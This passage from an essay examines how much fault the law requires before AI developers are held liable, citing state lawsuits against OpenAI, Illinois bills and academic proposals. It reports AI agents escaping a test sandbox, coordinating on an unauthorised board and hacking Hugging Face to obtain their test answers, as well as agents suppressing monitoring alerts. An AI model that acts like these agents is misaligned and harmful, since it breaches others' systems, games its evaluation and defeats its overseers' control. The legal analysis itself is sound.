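It is also hard to sincerely believe that the risk is exactly zero when informed people disagree. Suppose the sceptic is 90% sure that people like Christiano are wrong, but accepts that if they are right, the risk over three years is 15%. He should then put the risk at 1.5%, or 15,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill a million people. If he realises this, he is aware of a risk. He can avoid that conclusion only by being certain that they are wrong, and certainty in the face of serious warnings is some evidence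 that he has not thought about them carefully.

This reasoning has a limit, because many prominent people do think the danger is imaginary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump have both dismissed it, according to The Indian Express. A jury could not assume that an executive was worried merely because others in the industry were. If competent scientists disagree about the danger, a sceptic who has studied the evidence may not even be negligent.

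So I think the law is right to treat the worried executive who has no good reason for taking the risk as more blameworthy than the honest sceptic. The serious flaw is in how courts establish awareness. A frightened executive who publishes her estimate gives prosecutors their best evidence, while an equally frightened one who never writes anything down may pass for a sceptic. This adds to the incentive tort law already gives companies not to look for danger. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that Japan's nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient facts.

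However, Kierans and colleagues also cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which suggested that thorough records of how a company manages danger can significantly reduce its liability. They expect the same for AI developers. That is plausible for a developer that acts on what it finds, but Viscusi's results with mock jurors give reason to doubt it for a developer that finds a danger and accepts it.

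### What a pause proves

Stopping work on a model is evidence that somebody thought it was dangerous, but also that the developer did not disregard the danger. After Florida asked a court in September 2026 to restrict OpenAI's work, the company said it had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. The pause would count strongly in OpenAI's favour if a court judged its conduct during that period.

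A pause would not excuse what came before or after. Suppose an executive withholds a model for two months because her researchers report a 5% chance of disaster. If they then find a safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.01%, and she releases the model, the delay shows that she took the danger seriously. If nothing has changed except that a rival has launched, the delay shows that she knew about the risk and had a way to avoid it. Federal courts usually exclude evidence of safety measures taken after an accident when it is offered to prove fault, so that people aren't afraid to make repairs. That rule would not exclude evidence of a pause before the accident.

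Releasing a new model soon after calling for caution is more ambiguous. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his September essay. The essay asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, not to stop releasing models. The release date therefore proves little, though a prosecutor might present it as proof that Amodei ignored his own warning. The prosecutor would need to know what Anthropic's tests had found and whether anyone had asked for more time.

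## What standard of fault do AI laws and lawsuits apply to developers?

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer with a crime of recklessness. The governments that sued OpenAI in 2026 brought civil claims, and they can win most of those claims without proving what anyone at the company believed. Proposed laws differ in how much fault they require. One Illinois bill would protect developers from liability for a catastrophe unless they were at least reckless, while a campaign group's model bill would hold them liable no matter how careful they had been.

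### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models. It had reduced their safeguards and ran them as agents, which act with little human direction, in a "sandbox" that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

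Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

If people had done this, they would have committed several crimes. Slabe points out that an AI system is not a legal person and that no existing offence squarely fits the company. For example, the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, includes an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to someone who intentionally entered the computer without permission. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, so recklessness about what the agents might do would not be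 enough.

Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, making accusations that sound like recklessness. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office about more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

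But neither of his two legal claims is for recklessness. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts do not require intent for a violation. A statement can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the company believed it.

The second claim is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A criminal court makes a similar comparison when it decides whether a risk is unjustifiable. The judge in this case can make the comparison without first deciding whether OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger.

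Bonta's choice of claims makes the case much easier to prove. He alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Employees who saw the signs and ignored them may have been reckless, while those who missed them were negligent at most. A criminal prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt which of these happened, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has given his investigators little more than public information. An unfair competition claim may succeed either way.

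The penalties are small compared with the accusation. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much higher if the judge counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants.

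California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. Such an order could prevent a disaster, whereas prosecutors can bring a homicide charge only after someone has died. However, a victory for California would not establish that OpenAI was reckless.

The allegation of knowledge can still help California, because a judge who sets penalties under the Unfair Competition Law must consider whether the misconduct was wilful. Knowledge has also mattered in nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, relying on evidence that they knew it was dangerous.

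OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models. If every lab has failed to contain its agents, containing them may be difficult. But a common failing isn't proof of reasonable care, as with the tugs that carried no radios. Other companies' failures also don't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because they would not make its assurances true.

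OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now get around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That makes later incidents harder to excuse, because the company can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen another escape. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

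### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026, before the attack, Florida sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The defendants include Sam Altman personally. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, which range from liability without fault to conscious disregard of other people's safety.

| Claim | Fault that Florida must show |
|---|---|
| Unfair and deceptive practices (four claims) | None for a violation; "knew or should have known" for a penalty |
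| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care |
| Gross negligence | Conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety |
| Defective design | None |
| Failure to warn | That the danger was known or could have been |
| Fraud | Knowledge that a statement was false |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable conduct |

Plaintiffs in civil cases often plead several grades of fault, because if they fail to prove one, they may still prove another. Confusingly, Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each "willful" unfair practice even if the company didn't know its conduct was unfair but should have. A court could therefore find that OpenAI acted willfully without finding that anyone there noticed a problem.

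Florida blurs the degrees of fault in some of its allegations. For gross negligence, it alleges that the defendants were aware of the danger "or should have been", although a person must be aware of a danger to consciously disregard it. The stronger allegation is that Altman personally pushed out a version of ChatGPT without enough safety review, while the company ignored its own scientists' warnings. If Florida proves that, it may be able to recover punitive damages.

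The complaint also alleges that Altman and the company knew AI might cause human extinction and released ChatGPT anyway. Florida includes this allegation in its defective design claim to argue that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, even though that claim doesn't require proof of what anyone knew. But a fear about future AI is weak evidence that today's chatbot is defective, and the alleged deaths of ChatGPT users are much more relevant.

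In September a federal judge sent the Florida suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. In his motion, he calls ChatGPT a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" and presents Altman's calls for a slowdown as a request for government restraint, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

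"Reckless" there describes a product, which has no state of mind. To get a temporary order, Florida generally has to show that it will probably win the case, that waiting would cause irreparable harm and that the order would serve the public interest. The motion's weakness is that Florida sued over a chatbot's effects on Floridians but wants a county judge to decide who may approve a California company's research. OpenAI says that safety standards should apply to the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a late October account of the state's campaign against technology companies, mentions no ruling on the motion.

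Uthmeier also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI said ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Florida's manslaughter law is broader than the Model Penal Code's because it covers "culpable negligence", which the state's standard jury instructions extend to dangers the defendant reasonably should have known about. Proving negligence would be easier than proving that the company, rather than the gunman, caused the deaths. No charges are known to have followed. In September Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, which suggests he doubted existing law was enough.

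Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. Like California, they allege breaches of consumer protection law and public nuisance. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No developer could easily prove that, so such an order might amount to a ban if a judge granted it.

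### Suits by victims and their families

Dozens of private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, mostly over suicides, mental health crises and violence. In one of the first cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued in August 2025 after his suicide. These plaintiffs usually claim negligence and a defective product, so recklessness matters mainly if they want punitive damages.

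Victims of the Florida State University shooting and their families have also sued OpenAI. The company argued in October that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second argument matters because a product's maker can be strictly liable for a defect, while plaintiffs suing over a service need to prove negligence. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, go ahead. The plaintiffs in the shooting cases amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

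More than 30 suits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had flagged the alleged attacker's account in 2025 but had not told the police. This case is closer to recklessness than the others because employees may have had a warning about one identifiable person, not just general knowledge that some users are dangerous. If they considered the warning and sincerely thought the user was harmless, they were negligent at most. OpenAI has called the shooting a tragedy and says it has strengthened its safeguards.

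### The Illinois bills

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would make recklessness the minimum fault required for liability in the worst disasters. Developers of the most advanced models would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them "intentionally or recklessly" (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). These harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

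A careless developer could then owe less after a larger disaster. If its carelessness killed 99 people and a court awarded $10 million for each death, it would owe $990 million. If the same mistake killed 100 people, it would owe nothing unless the families could prove that it was reckless.

The bill would also protect a careless sceptic who never looked at the evidence, but not an executive who worried about the risk and took it for a poor reason. It is defensible to blame the executive more, but compensation has never depended on that ranking, and the bill would give developers more reason not to investigate. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually consider state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

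OpenAI says the bill's approach reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Supporters could add that, without the bill, one criminal's misuse of a model might bankrupt a developer that had taken only ordinary risks. That danger might justify a cap on damages, but it is a poor reason to deny victims any compensation.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and a system for reporting incidents. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. According to Munis, that liability would not depend on recklessness. But the bill would do little for the adult victims of a catastrophe, who would still rely on ordinary tort law. In April, when SB 3444 was in a Senate committee, experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass. Neither bill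 is known to have become law.

### California's and New York's statutes

The two best-known state laws on advanced AI do not make developers liable for catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Most of these duties apply regardless of the developer's state of mind, so a developer that misses a deadline breaks the law whether it forgot the deadline or chose to ignore it. Fault matters mainly for public statements. A developer may not make a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

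New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That test resembles negligence, but it would have applied before anyone was hurt. The final law dropped the test. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against such harms. Both states considered a general duty of care but enacted transparency requirements instead.

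Clear duties are easier to enforce than a standard of reasonable care, but they can miss important events. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who found that the new state statutes arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. California, for instance, normally requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. SB 53's maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. Anthropic would take in that much in about eight minutes at its reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

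### Liability without fault

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, proposes the reverse of SB 3444. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The threshold is almost the same as SB 3444's, at 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, but the deaths could accumulate over a year.

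The model bill classes the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, because reasonable care can't remove the danger. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously. If one company built on another's model, victims could recover full damages from either, and the companies would divide the cost between themselves. Ordinary users and businesses that only deploy a model would be exempt.

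Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove what a developer knew. Strict liability also removes the advantage of ignorance, because a developer pays whether or not it looked for the danger. The strongest objection is that liability does not deter a developer beyond the amount it can pay. A million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion, but a company that would be bankrupted by $1 trillion has no financial reason to worry about the rest.

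Weil proposes to address this problem by combining strict liability with punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose each release of a certain kind of model carries a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that costs $5 million and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, which the developer could never pay. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million per release. If a court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the small accident happens, the developer expects to pay 1/100 × $1 billion, or $10 million, per release for the disaster risk, which gives it a reason to prevent the disaster.

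That award would be 200 times the compensation, far above the ratios the Supreme Court usually accepts. Punitive damages also normally require conscious wrongdoing, a requirement that Weil would drop. Whoever sets the award has to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Someone must also sue, and the victim of the Hugging Face attack, the kind of small incident Weil has in mind, chose a partnership over a lawsuit.

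### Failure to prevent harm

Prosecutors could bring charges for Slabe's proposed crime even if no victim were willing to sue. They would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using the system internally would count as deployment, so the offence could cover tests like OpenAI's. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe modelled the offence on the English offence of failing to prevent fraud, and describes it as negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

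The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has suggested treating a company's AI like an employee, so that the company would be liable for its conduct under the existing American rule. Slabe objects that, as under that rule now, the company's precautions would make no difference to its liability. Courts would also have to attribute a guilty mind to the company based on patterns of harmful behaviour, which would be difficult and expensive to prove. The offence Slabe proposes requires no guilty mind, and the company would supply the evidence about its safeguards, which it already holds.

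He rejects strict criminal liability because it would condemn careful developers along with careless ones and might deter useful work. The offence he proposes may protect careful developers less well than he hopes, because nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for an autonomous AI system. Jurors would decide that after a disaster, with the same hindsight as the jurors in the drawbridge experiment. A legislature could reduce this problem by listing the required precautions in advance, though the list would soon be out of date.

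### Making negligence easier to prove

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main standard but change it in two ways. First, he would let people recover for purely financial or emotional losses, which negligence law usually does little to protect against, when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Second, he would borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If the brakes of a new car fail, a court may let the jury infer a defect even though the owner can't identify it. Similarly, if a model did something closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

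Both changes would have helped Hugging Face if it had wanted to sue, because it could have relied on the hacking itself instead of having to find the mistake in OpenAI's sandbox. However, a jury that blamed the developer for almost every serious malfunction would in effect be applying something close to strict liability. Even with both changes, developers would still have an incentive not to investigate, so Ramakrishnan also wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

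| Instrument | Fault required | Trigger | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | None for unfair competition; unreasonableness for nuisance | Unsafe testing and misleading statements | Court orders, loss of profits, $2,500 per violation | No ruling |
| Florida v. OpenAI | From none to conscious disregard | Harm to users and misleading statements | Court orders, damages, up to $10,000 per wilful violation | No known ruling on the motion |
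| Suits over deaths | Negligence, or none if the product is defective | Death or injury | Damages | OpenAI seeking dismissal of some |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Recklessness | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Ordinary damages, if the developer was reckless | Not known to have passed |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Apparently none | Harm to a child | Liability for the harm | Not known to have passed |
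| California SB 53 | None for most duties | Failure to publish, report or follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None for most duties | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | None | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in damage or major disruption of infrastructure | Damages, and usually up to $5 million per violation | Model bill |
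| Weil's proposal | None | Any harm, with extra damages for a near-catastrophe | Compensation and punitive damages | Academic proposal |
| Slabe's offence | Negligence, which the company must disprove | Harm above a threshold | Conviction and supervision | Proposal |
| Ramakrishnan's changes | Negligence, which a jury may infer | Harm, including some financial loss | Damages | Proposal to courts |

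SB 3444 is the only bill or statute in the table that makes recklessness a condition of liability, and it does so to protect developers. Most of the others apply only after someone is harmed. The transparency statutes and the requests for court orders can apply earlier, but they don't require a finding about what the developer believed. If nobody dies, none of these instruments would punish the executive who releases a model she believes has a 5% chance of killing a million people.
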